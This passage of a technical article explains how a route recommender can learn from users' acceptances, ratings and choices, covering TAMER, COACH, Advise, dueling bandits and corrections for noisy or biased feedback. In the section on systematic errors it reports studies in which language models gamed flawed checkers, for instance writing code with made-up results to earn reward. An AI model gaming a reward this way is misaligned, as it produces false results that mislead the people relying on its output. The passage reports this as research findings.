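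A designer can replace r with r − b, where the baseline b is any number that does not depend on which route the service showed. This changes individual updates but not their average. The usual baseline is the policy's average reward. When all routes are equally likely to be shown, that average is 0.483 − 0.25, or 0.233, so an acceptance counts as +0.517 and a rejection as −0.483. Route A's probability now rises to 0.39 instead of 0.42 after an acceptance, and falls to 0.28 instead of 0.31 after a rejection.

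Route C's average reward is +0.05, so without a baseline, showing C tends to raise its probability. C's probability still falls overall, but only because the updates from showing A and B lower it by more. With the baseline, showing C lowers its probability on average. In this example, the baseline also cuts the variance of the changes to A's score by a quarter, so 36 responses give the precision that would otherwise take 48.

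The threshold of 0.25 already acts as a fixed baseline, since +0.75 and −0.25 are 1 and 0 with 0.25 subtracted. Without it, a rejection would give a reward of 0 and leave the policy unchanged. The policy would still learn to avoid rejected routes, but only by raising the probability of other routes when users accept them.

A single response can change the policy a lot, as when A's probability rose from 0.33 to 0.42. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used refinement, removes the incentive to keep raising a probability once it exceeds its value at the time of data collection by a set proportion. With a limit of 20% and many small steps, A's probability would stop rising at about 0.40.

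The policy gradient suits data in which the designer has assigned a fixed reward to each kind of response, as Cursor did for its Tab model. It needs new responses to the current policy's recommendations, and it relies on an acceptance meaning the same thing whenever it occurs.

### TAMER: the response as a rating to predict

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, 2009), a person watches a program act and sends it positive or negative signals. The program learns to predict those signals and takes whichever action it predicts the person will rate highest. It does not add up the signals it predicts for later actions, because, as *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) explains, human trainers already consider an action's long-term consequences when they judge it.

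Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to neural networks that work from screen images. Their network produces a prediction H(s, a) for action a in state s, and training minimizes

w × (H(s, a) − h)²,

where h is the person's signal and w is the estimated probability that the signal refers to that action. People react with a delay, so the researchers spread each signal over the actions of the period from 4 seconds to 0.2 seconds before it. To keep the trainer's work short, they prepared the image-processing part of the network without any human feedback, and they reused stored signals for extra updates.

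After 15 minutes of human feedback, a program trained with this method played the Atari game Bowling better than people, and often better than its own trainer. At the time, several deep reinforcement learning methods that trained for days scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

Suppose all predictions start at 0 and each response moves the prediction for the route shown halfway to the reward. If the commuter accepts route A, its prediction rises to 0.375, and the policy then shows A every time. One rejection lowers the prediction to 0.063, which is still the highest. A second lowers it to −0.094, below the 0 predicted for B and C, so the policy switches to one of them.

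This all-or-nothing choice works when a trainer watches every move and can correct any mistake. In a route recommender, a few unlucky rejections could keep the system from recommending the best route, so a service that uses TAMER's approach needs a separate source of exploration.

The delay weights do not transfer well to driving either. They assign a signal only to what came before it, but a driver may leave a route because of something further ahead.

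However, this approach lets a service train on responses to earlier versions of the policy as well as the current one, because fitting predictions to recorded signals is ordinary supervised learning. For acceptances and rejections, the fitted model is a compliance model. Training on old and new responses together works only if they are on the same scale, and the next method assumes they are not.

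### COACH: the response as an advantage

Human trainers tend to give a lot of feedback early and much less later. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note this pattern in several TAMER studies and mention fatigue as a possible cause. To look for a less tiring signal, they had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a program to play a version of Super Mario. The program learned only from key presses during the study, but later simulations suggested that it could also have learned from the visitors' facial expressions.

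Another explanation is that trainers judge an action against what the learner usually does, so they praise a good action less once the learner does it every time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that could separate this explanation from fatigue. The researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares. Each participant learned beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog cut straight across the forbidden squares, an alright dog took a safe detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

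Each participant watched a dog walk to the goal three times. The dog behaved according to its description on the first two walks, but on the third every dog took the safe detour, so all participants judged the same first step of that walk. On a scale from −50 to 50, their average response was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Responses varied widely within each group, but the group that had seen a bad dog differed clearly from the other two. Fatigue does not easily explain why one group praised the same step that the others punished.

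MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. In symbols,

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and V is the expected total from following the policy throughout.

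When the service makes one decision per trip, Q is the route's expected reward and V is the policy's average reward. If the policy shows all three routes equally often, B's advantage is 0.30 − 0.233, or about +0.067. If it shows A 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the average rises to 0.333 and B's advantage falls to about −0.033. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage therefore encourages B early in training and discourages it later, even though their opinion of the route hasn't changed.

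Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has almost the same formula as the policy gradient. The trainer's signal f replaces the reward, and the learner needs no baseline because the trainer has in effect already subtracted one. If the commuter responds to B with f = 0.067 under the equal policy, B's probability rises from 0.333 to about 0.341. If the service put +0.75 into the formula after an accepted A, A's probability would rise to the same 0.42 as before, so COACH differs from the policy gradient in what the signal means.

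The researchers prove that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves towards a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. Their dog experiment supports this condition only in part. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, the advantage of that step is zero, but participants gave the step feedback of −18.3. They seem to have punished the lack of progress. Feedback therefore depends on the learner's current policy, as COACH requires, but it is not exactly the advantage.

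To test COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH applied each signal to the robot's movement about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the movements before that, reaching much further back for +4. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

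Three of these were simple reactions, such as following a ball. The other two combined parts that the trainer taught separately. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and rewarded the whole sequence with +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the combined ones.

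TAMER also tended to forget, and the researchers constructed a case that shows why. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. That reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the predicted rating for staying still below the one for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal strengthens the action that earned it.

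These robot tests are demonstrations more than measurements, because the trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, and the results are descriptive. COACH's theoretical support is stronger. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, August 2026), a review, credits COACH with a convergence result and lists none for TAMER, Deep TAMER or Advise. That result depends on how COACH interprets feedback, so it does not guarantee that the policy is best by any other measure.

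A driver's acceptance probably does not work like an advantage. A trainer estimates the learner's policy by watching it act, while a driver sees one recommendation at a time and mostly compares it with the default route. Satisfaction ratings are more likely to work like advantages. A commuter used to poor advice might give route B five stars in the first month and three stars a year later, after the service has improved. TAMER would average the two ratings, and the result would not describe either period. COACH would use each rating once, while the policy that prompted it was still in service.

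### Advise: the response as a label

A user's response could also be a statement about which action is right. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a method called Advise, which treats each response as a "right" or "wrong" label with a known chance of error. The paper calls the general approach policy shaping, but in the COACH work that term means praising an imperfect action while it is still an improvement.

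Let C be the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, and let d be the number of positive responses to an action minus the number of negative ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right as

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

With C = 0.8 and d = 2, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Equal numbers of positive and negative responses give 0.5, the starting value. If C is 0.5, the feedback is random and the probability stays at 0.5. If C is below 0.5, positive feedback lowers the action's probability.

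The commuter has three routes, and the method assumes that exactly one is right. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the rule in a form that covers this case. They give each action a weight of C^d × (1 − C)^(−d), or (C / (1 − C))^d. With C = 0.8, each extra positive response multiplies the weight by 4. One acceptance of A gives weights of 4, 1 and 1 and raises A's probability to 0.67. Two acceptances give 16, 1 and 1 and raise it to 0.89, compared with 0.94 if A had only one rival. A single rejection, with no acceptances, lowers it to 0.11.

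The method then multiplies these weights by the probabilities from an ordinary learning algorithm. Suppose an algorithm trained on travel times gives A 0.20, B 0.30 and C 0.50. After two acceptances of A, the products are 3.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the combined policy shows A with probability 0.80, B with 0.075 and C with 0.125. The user's responses never enter the reward. According to *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), this is why methods of this type had outperformed those that add human feedback to the reward.

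A NeurIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping* objected that Advise does turn labels into values, because it counts them. In a route recommender, this counting can strongly favour a route only because it was shown more often. Suppose the service has shown A 100 times and B 300 times, and users accept them at their true rates of 60% and 55%. A has 60 acceptances and 40 rejections, so d is 20. B has 165 acceptances and 135 rejections, so d is 30. Advise therefore favours B over A by a factor of 4^10, or about a million, even though users accept A at a higher rate.

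The formula gives this result because it treats disagreement as error. If one route were right for everyone and each response were correct 80% of the time, a lead of 10 would be overwhelming evidence. But the 45% who reject B want different things from a route than those who accept it, so their responses aren't mistakes. The method is better suited to repeated responses from one person about one trip, where an error rate can measure how often that person presses the wrong button or rejects a good route for a passing reason.

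Erskine and colleagues address three limits of the original method, which needs a value for C in advance, handles only one trainer and requires a lot of feedback. Their version estimates each trainer's reliability together with the best actions, and gives reliable trainers more weight. It also requests feedback only on the actions with the most uncertain estimates. In tests on three simple games and a simulated blood-glucose control task for diabetes, requesting feedback selectively sped up learning in most cases. A program simulated the feedback of trainers with varying skill, so the tests do not show how well the method handles honest differences of opinion. Applied to drivers, it could rate someone who dislikes motorways as an unreliable trainer.

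### Dueling Recommendation: a choice between two routes

If the service displays two routes, the user's choice gives a direct comparison. *Preference-Centric Route Recommendation* (Yang, Pan and Zhu, 2025) proposes an algorithm for this case called Dueling Recommendation. In each round, it draws two routes independently from the policy for that user, observes which one the user takes, and updates the policy.

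The aim is to recommend the route with the highest Borda score, a measure from voting theory. A route's score is the sum of the probabilities that the user prefers it to each of the other routes, divided by the total number of routes. If a commuter prefers A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with probability 0.8, and B to C with probability 0.7, the scores are 0.47 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.17 for C. At least one route always has the highest score, even if the user's preferences are circular, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A model that gives each route a single fixed quality cannot represent circular preferences.

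The service does not know these probabilities, so it estimates the scores from the choices. If the user picks the route drawn first, that route's estimate for the round is

1 / (N × p × q),

where N is the number of routes, p is the probability of drawing the first route and q is the probability of drawing the second. All other estimates for the round are zero. If the user picks the second route, every estimate is zero and the policy does not change.

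With three equally likely routes, if A is drawn first and beats B, A's estimate is 1 / (3 × 1/3 × 1/3) = 3. This is far above any possible Borda score, but the algorithm draws the pair in that order only one time in nine. On average, the comparison contributes 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 of the probability that A beats B, which is its exact share of A's Borda score. Dividing by p and q ensures that pairs the policy rarely shows also contribute their correct share on average. Sometimes the algorithm draws the same route twice, but in the long run this adds the same amount to every route's estimate, so it does not affect how the routes rank.

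The new policy gives each route a probability of

(1 − γ) × exp(η × S) / (sum of exp(η × S) over all routes) + γ / N,

where S is the total of the route's estimates so far, η is the learning rate and γ is the share of recommendations that the service makes at random. With η = 0.03 and γ = 0.3, a win for A over B moves the probabilities from one third each to about 0.348 for A and 0.326 for B and C. No route can fall below 0.10. These are the settings that the researchers' theorem prescribes for about 120 rounds with three routes.

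Over T trips, the expected regret is at most 3 × (N log N)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where each trip's regret is the gap between the best route's Borda score and the average Borda score of the two routes shown. If the number of trips grows eightfold, this bound grows only fourfold, so the average regret per trip tends to zero. Comparable algorithms that receive a direct score for each route have regret that grows as T^(1/2). Regret grows faster here because the algorithm must keep showing weaker routes to obtain comparisons.

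For three routes and 1,000 trips, the limit on total loss is about 446, or 0.45 per trip, when the largest possible loss per trip is 0.67. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year would take two years to make that many. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, but the guarantee alone gives an individual user little assurance. The log T guarantee of Gollapudi and colleagues is much stronger, but Yang and colleagues more realistically allow users to choose inconsistently.

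They tested the algorithm in simulation on a small road network where travel times rose with traffic, using three pairs of start and end points and 10, 100 or 1,000 users. In all three cases, regret eventually followed the shape of the theoretical limit, and average regret per user was slightly lower with more users. They did not compare the algorithm with any others.

The simulated users were also simpler than the theory allows, because their preferences depended only on travel cost. A user chose route i over route j with probability equal to j's cost divided by the sum of both costs. If the commuter's predicted times of 30, 26 and 24 minutes were the costs, C would have the highest Borda score, although only 30% of users approve of it. The simulation therefore tests how the algorithm learns in changing traffic, but not how well it would learn the kinds of preferences that led Samson and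 Sumi's drivers to leave the recommended route. Every simulated user also took one of the two routes offered, while a real driver can ignore both.

### Rewards or messages

Psychologists disagree about what people are doing when they praise or scold. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional view that rewards and punishments work on learners in the same way as other pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet does it again to get another sticker. On the rival view, the sticker is a message, and the child infers that using the toilet must be the right thing to do because the parents would not hand out stickers for nothing.

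The two views predict the same behaviour for a single choice but different behaviour when a task has several steps. A person who uses feedback to communicate will praise each correct step, so a learner that maximizes praise can keep repeating those steps without finishing the task.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues looked for this pattern in a simple online game where participants had to teach virtual dogs to follow a path into a house and stay out of the garden. In one experiment, 39 people each judged 24 moves on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers added up the feedback for a six-step loop along the path, through the garden and back to the start. For 36 of the 39 people the total was positive, with an average of +1.20, so a dog maximizing its reward would have kept repeating the loop. Participants could have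 foreseen this, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

The dogs in that experiment did not learn. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used learning programs instead. Four types of program were designed to maximize total reward, and two to infer which behaviour the teacher wanted. The study had three versions with 180 participants each. Two versions used dogs, and the third used a virtual child who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

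All types of program learned to stay on the path. Those that inferred the teacher's goal generally finished the task, while the reward maximizers often wandered along the path collecting praise without finishing. Programs that were better at maximizing reward tended to do worse. Participants did not respond by cutting their praise for the intermediate steps, and in two of the three versions they gave somewhat more of it to some of the reward maximizers.

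People also seem to interpret punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expected harmless punishments that communicated disapproval to be as effective as harmful ones.

One defense of the reward view is that teachers do reduce their praise, but slowly. In a longer experiment from 2019, the dog did the task perfectly for a week of game days, and by the end the reward from the six-step loop was no longer significantly greater than zero. Ho and colleagues answer that praise for the individual steps never disappeared, and that a teacher who wanted to prevent loops could have cut it much sooner.

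Another reply is that the problem is the rewards people give, not maximizing them. In simulations by the same researchers, a teacher who rewarded only entering the house, and punished entering the garden or walking backwards, taught all six types of program. People could have used this strategy but seldom did. Treating human feedback as reward has also worked in practice. MacGlashan and colleagues cite an artificial arm and a chat-room program that learned this way, although the chat-room project had trouble when users' feedback tailed off.

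Another objection is that, in neuroscience studies, praise activates some of the same brain areas as food and money. Ho and colleagues reply that the brain could represent praise and these other rewards in the same way but still learn from praise differently, by first inferring what the other person meant.

The experiments make a good case that people who set out to teach use feedback to communicate. The evidence is narrow given the number of papers, because the same few researchers co-wrote most of them and the teaching experiments used very small grids. Bahrpeyma's review adopts their conclusion and describes this research's central theoretical contribution as the recognition that human feedback differs from an ordinary reward.

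Most drivers, however, accept a route to get where they are going, not to teach the app. When a commuter takes route B, the engineers assign the value of +0.75. The driver in Samson and Sumi's study who hoped that the app would learn his usual route was an exception, because he was sending a message in the psychologists' sense. If the service also makes only one decision per trip, the policy has no loop to exploit, and treating acceptances as rewards avoids this problem.

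Rewarding each instruction that the driver follows favours routes with more turns. At +0.75 per turn, a direct route with four turns earns 3 and a winding one with eight turns earns 6. The simplest remedy is to give one reward for the whole trip. If the service needs signals along the way, it can use potential-based shaping, which assigns a value to each position and rewards only changes in that value. For instance, it could add a point for each kilometre closer to the destination and subtract one for each kilometre further away. A loop then earns nothing, because the car ends up where it began. Bahrpeyma's review confirms that adding such a term leaves the best policies unchanged as long as the position values stay fixed.

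### Matching the rule to the data

The pairings in the table follow from each rule's assumptions, not from a test of all the rules on the same trips. A service can also combine rules, for example by using a policy gradient for everyday acceptances and Advise for one user's repeated corrections.

| Data | Suitable rule | What a response means | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh acceptances and rejections, one route per trip | Policy gradient with a baseline | A reward whose value the designer sets | Single responses are noisy, and old ones come from another policy |
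| Stored responses from several versions of the policy | TAMER-style prediction with added exploration | A rating on a fixed scale | Users' standards change as the service improves |
| Ratings from people who compare new advice with what they usually get | COACH | An advantage over the current policy | Users see too little of the policy to judge it |
| Repeated corrections by one user on the same trip | Advise | A label that is right with probability C | Routes shown more often gain larger counts |
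| Choices between two displayed routes | Dueling Recommendation | A comparison | Learning is slow, and users may refuse both |
| Responses to each turn | Policy gradient with one reward per trip, or with potential-based shaping | Evidence about part of a route | Rewards for single steps favour detours and loops |

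## Correcting random errors and systematic bias

All of these update rules treat the recorded responses as correct, but some are wrong. A commuter may tap the wrong route, a phone may lose its signal, or a driver may follow a route they dislike because the app has already started guidance. Some errors only mean that the service needs more data. Others change which route the policy learns to recommend, and collecting more data then reinforces the wrong recommendation.

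Most experiments on this subject use simulated robots or language models graded by programs, and a few test real people. The evidence about drivers comes mainly from Samson and Sumi's interview study.

### Random error and bias on the commuter's routes

Suppose a fault flips 20% of responses, whichever route the policy showed. Route A has a true approval rate of 0.60. The log records 80% of its approvals correctly and counts 20% of its disapprovals as approvals, so A's recorded rate is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.56. B's recorded rate is 0.53 instead of 0.55, and C's is 0.38 instead of 0.30. The routes stay in the same order, but the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03.

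The number of responses needed to tell two routes apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so flips multiply it by about 2.8. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the service needs about 1,530 responses per route without flips and 4,320 with them.

Now suppose the log is accurate, but the app highlights B on the screen and 20% of the users who dislike B follow it anyway. B's recorded rate is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64, which is higher than A's. A policy trained on these responses will settle on B and lose 0.05 approvals per trip, no matter how many trips it trains on.

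One formula covers both cases. Let FA be the false-acceptance rate, the share of users who disapprove but appear in the log as accepting. Let FR be the false-rejection rate, the share who approve but appear as rejecting. A route with true approval p then has a recorded rate of

FA + (1 − FA − FR) × p.

The factor J = 1 − FA − FR is called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that it determines both the size and the direction of the average learning signal when training on noisy rewards. When 20% of responses are flipped, J is 0.6. If J is 0, the responses carry no information, and if it is negative, the policy learns to prefer the worse routes. The routes keep their correct order as long as J is positive and both error rates are the same for every route. The highlight makes the error rates unequal, because it gives B a false-acceptance rate of 0.2 and leaves A's at 0.

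Even uniform errors can lead to bad suggestions when the service compares a route's approval rate with a fixed threshold. If an acceptance earns +0.75 and a rejection earns −0.25, a route is worth suggesting when more than 25% of drivers approve of it. If 20% of responses are flipped, a route with a true approval rate of only 8.3% has a recorded rate of 25%, so the app could interrupt drivers to suggest a route that nine in ten of them dislike.

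### Correcting for known error rates

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a correction from supervised learning. The service gives a recorded acceptance the reward x and a recorded rejection the reward y, and chooses them so that the errors cancel on average:

(1 − FR) × x + FR × y = 0.75

FA × x + (1 − FA) × y = −0.25.

The first equation covers users who approve of the route, and the second covers users who do not. Subtracting one from the other gives x − y = 1/J, and the solution is

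x = 0.75 + FR/J and y = −0.25 − FA/J.

With 20% flips, the corrected reward is about 1.083 for a recorded acceptance and about −0.583 for a recorded rejection. Route A's average reward is then 0.56 × 1.083 − 0.44 × 0.583 = 0.35, the same as without errors, and B and C return to 0.30 and 0.05. When B is highlighted, its FA is 0.2, FR is 0 and J is 0.8, so the reward for a recorded acceptance is still 0.75, but the reward for a recorded rejection is −0.50. B's average is 0.64 × 0.75 − 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.30, so A again has the highest average.

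The correction widens the gap between A and B back to 0.05, but it also widens the scatter of individual responses by the same factor. It therefore does not restore the lost information, and the service still needs about 2.8 times the data. This agrees with the theorem of Wang, Liu and Li, in which the upper bound on the data required grows with 1/J². Because the variance grows without limit as J approaches 0, they suggest mixing the corrected and raw rewards, which adds a little bias but reduces the noise. In their tests on five Atari games, the correction raised average scores by 84.6% with 10% of rewards wrong and by 80.8% with 30% wrong.

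If the error rates are the same for all routes and the policy only has to rank them, the correction does little more than a higher learning rate would. It is most useful when the rates differ between routes or when a threshold matters.

### Misjudged error rates

Correcting the errors requires knowing the error rates, which can't be determined from the service's logs when users' real preferences differ. A recorded approval rate of 56% for A could mean 60% approval with 20% of responses flipped, or 56% approval with none flipped. Wang, Liu and Li can estimate the error rates from repeated observations, but only if the true reward for an action is always the same.

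Misjudging a flip rate that all routes share does little harm. If the service assumes 10% flips when the true figure is 20%, it estimates A's approval at (0.56 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.575 and B's at 0.538, which still ranks them correctly. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves a similar result for a policy gradient method used to train language models, showing that wrong estimates of shared rates only rescale the update. However, assuming a flip rate above 50% reverses the order because it makes J negative.

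A wrong rate for one route can change the recommendation. The table shows what happens when the service corrects route B's recorded rate of 0.64 and compares it with route A's 0.60.

| Assumed share of B's dislikers who follow it anyway | B's corrected approval | Route recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | B |
| 5% | 0.62 | B |
| 10% | 0.60 | Tie |
| 20% (true share) | 0.55 | A |
| 30% | 0.49 | A |

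If the estimate is only half the true share, A loses its lead. If the estimate is too high, A stays ahead, but B could then rank below a worse route with 50% approval.

The service can measure the share by asking a random sample of users what they thought of B. Suppose it surveys roughly 440 users and finds 200 who disliked the route, 40 of whom had followed it anyway. The 95% confidence interval for the share is then about 14.5% to 25.5%, which puts B's approval between 0.52 and 0.58, below A's.

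El Mansouri and colleagues did something similar for language models that solve school maths problems. They set aside 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, to measure how often an automatic grader was wrong. They also ran tests in which they flipped correct rewards at known rates. The table gives the results for a small model, which reached 74.3% accuracy when all rewards were correct.

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
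|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

The correction recovered between a fifth and just over half of the loss. With real graders and estimated error rates, it added 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that an evaluator's error rates vary with the task and may shift as the agent improves, so a correction that assumes fixed rates can leave some bias. In a route recommender, a new screen design could also change the error rates, and the service would have to measure them again.

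### How much error learning tolerates

People make a fair number of mistakes even when they try to judge correctly, and the design of the question affects how many. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared simulated robots by a set criterion, so the researchers could check the answers. The experts got 12.8% of their preferences wrong when they compared two robots at a time and 10.8% when they used an interactive display of larger groups.

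Such errors mostly slow learning if they are random. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaced a share of simulated ratings with random ones, and learning slowed as the share rose. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach the same conclusion from 58 studies of language models whose automatic graders make mistakes. One model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, a different model collapsed with 30% flipped.

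Random errors can also make the final policy worse if training stops after a fixed number of steps or includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the policy stays closer to where it started. This matters for a deployed recommender because its engineers have good reason to limit how far each update moves the policy.

Systematic errors can do much more damage than random errors at the same rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums with decimals and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

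Wrongly accepting answers was worse. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When it accepted anything containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began to write code with made-up results. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. The highlighted route resembles these planted words more than random flips, because the policy can produce more false acceptances by recommending B more often.

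A filter designed for random mistakes may not remove systematic ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on a program's comparisons of pairs of movements, some of which were wrong. The learner used RIME, a method that looks for random errors and removes or reverses them. The final scores for a running robot were as follows.

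| Share of wrong answers | Errors spread at random | Errors on pairs the learner found hardest to separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 550 |
| 20% | 555 | 455 |
| 30% | 473 | 182 |
| 40% | 309 | 2 |

Scores varied widely between the five runs in each setting. For a walking robot, the concentrated errors often did less damage than random ones. On the running task, RIME was the best of four methods in only 6% of the settings, although the other three had no filter for errors.

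Mistakes between nearly equal options can be fairly harmless. In the same study, a vision-language model chose the wrong image 46% of the time, mostly among images that looked almost the same. It still taught a program to balance a pole tolerably well, while random errors at that rate led to complete failure. Likewise, a service loses 0.05 approvals per trip if it confuses A with B, compared with 0.30 if it confuses A with C.

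### Unequal exposure and propensity weighting

The policy causes another bias because it determines how often each route is shown. Suppose it shows A 80 times and B 20 times in 100 trips, and users accept A 48 times (60%) and B 11 times (55%). Counting only acceptances would make A look more than four times as good as B.

Propensity weighting divides each acceptance by the probability with which the policy chose the route. An acceptance of A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one of B counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted totals are 60 for A and 55 for B, and dividing them by the 100 trips recovers the approval rates of 0.60 and 0.55. Each trip with B represents five trips on which the policy could have shown it.

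In this case, the service could simply have divided 48 by 80 and 11 by 20. Weighting is necessary when the propensities depend on the situation. Suppose the approval rate in light traffic is 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B, and in heavy traffic it is 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. The policy shows B on 80% of trips in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic, and A on the rest. After 100 trips in each kind of traffic, the log contains the following.

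| Route | Light traffic: accepted / shown | Heavy traffic: accepted / shown | Simple acceptance rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 / 20 | 40 / 80 | 0.54 | (14/0.2 + 40/0.8) / 200 = 0.60 |
| B | 52 / 80 | 9 / 20 | 0.61 | (52/0.8 + 9/0.2) / 200 = 0.55 |

The simple rates favour B because the policy mostly showed it when users were easy to please. The weighted rates restore the right order, even if the service's operators don't know which circumstances affected the users, as long as the service stored the propensities.

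A service can use the same method to update the policy with responses to an earlier version. It multiplies each reward by the new policy's probability of showing that route, divided by the old policy's. If the new version shows A and B equally often, the 100 trips give an estimated acceptance rate of (48 × 0.5/0.8 + 11 × 0.5/0.2) / 100 = 0.575, which is correctly halfway between the two routes' rates.

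Weighting increases the variance of the estimates. After the first 100 trips, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.06 for A and 0.16 for B, while the gap between the routes is only 0.05. The estimates come out at exactly 0.60 and 0.55 only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If the policy showed B on only 2% of trips, each acceptance of B would count 50 times and the variance of B's estimate would be about 11 times as large.

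Engineers often cap the weights to limit the variance, but this brings back some bias. With a cap of 10, a route shown 2% of the time would have an estimated approval of 0.11 instead of 0.55. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips reduces the variance with less distortion. If the policy never shows C, weighting can't correct the estimate, because there are no responses to weight.

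Weighting also doesn't correct recording errors. Every response to a highlighted B is distorted in the same way, so weighting accurately estimates the wrong number, 0.64. The service has to correct the reward as well.

### Habits and frequent users

Developers can partly correct for habit using ordinary logs. In Samson and Sumi's study, drivers began 43% of trips on their regular route. If drivers took A out of habit on all those trips, and on the rest responded according to their true opinions, accepting A 60% of the time and B 55%, A's acceptance rate would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.77 and B's would be 0.57 × 0.55 = 0.31. Habit would widen the gap from 0.05 to 0.46.

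A service that has estimated each user's default route can include it in the compliance model, or compare A and B among people who normally drive neither. It should not remove the effect of habit for everyone, because a commuter who likes familiar roads may really prefer A. That commuter's choice is still poor evidence that a newcomer would like A. Some rejections don't reflect the driver's opinion of the route. One of Samson and Sumi's drivers ignored the app on trips she knew because she did not want to become dependent on it.

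Designers face a similar choice with frequent users, because they must decide whether to count each trip equally or each person equally. Suppose ten commuters each make 40 trips a month, and 100 occasional users make one each. The commuters approve of A 70% of the time and B 40%, while the occasional users approve of A 30% of the time and B 80%. Averaged over trips, A has the higher approval rate, 0.62 to 0.48. Averaged over people, B has the higher rate, 0.76 to 0.34. The service can compute either average from its logs, since switching from trips to people only requires dividing each response's weight by the user's number of trips.

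A service can also choose a separate winner for each group. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that a single shared policy often neglects minority preferences, while a separate policy for each user has too few responses to learn from and is hard to test before release. Their method learns a small, fixed number of policies from "good" and "bad" labels. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels, refits the models and repeats. Users outside a group still have a small influence on its model, which prevents overfitting when the group has few members.

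In simulated walking and running tasks with sparse and noisy labels, this method served users better overall than either a single policy or individual policies. For the commuters and occasional users, it would allow A for one group and B for the other.

### Biases that require an experiment

Screen order has a large effect on which route users choose. In Amap's tests, more than nine in ten users took the first route on the list. Defaults can have an even stronger effect. According to Samson and Sumi, Waze immediately starts guidance on the route it has chosen and leaves the driver to look for alternatives. A driver who does nothing therefore appears to have accepted that route.

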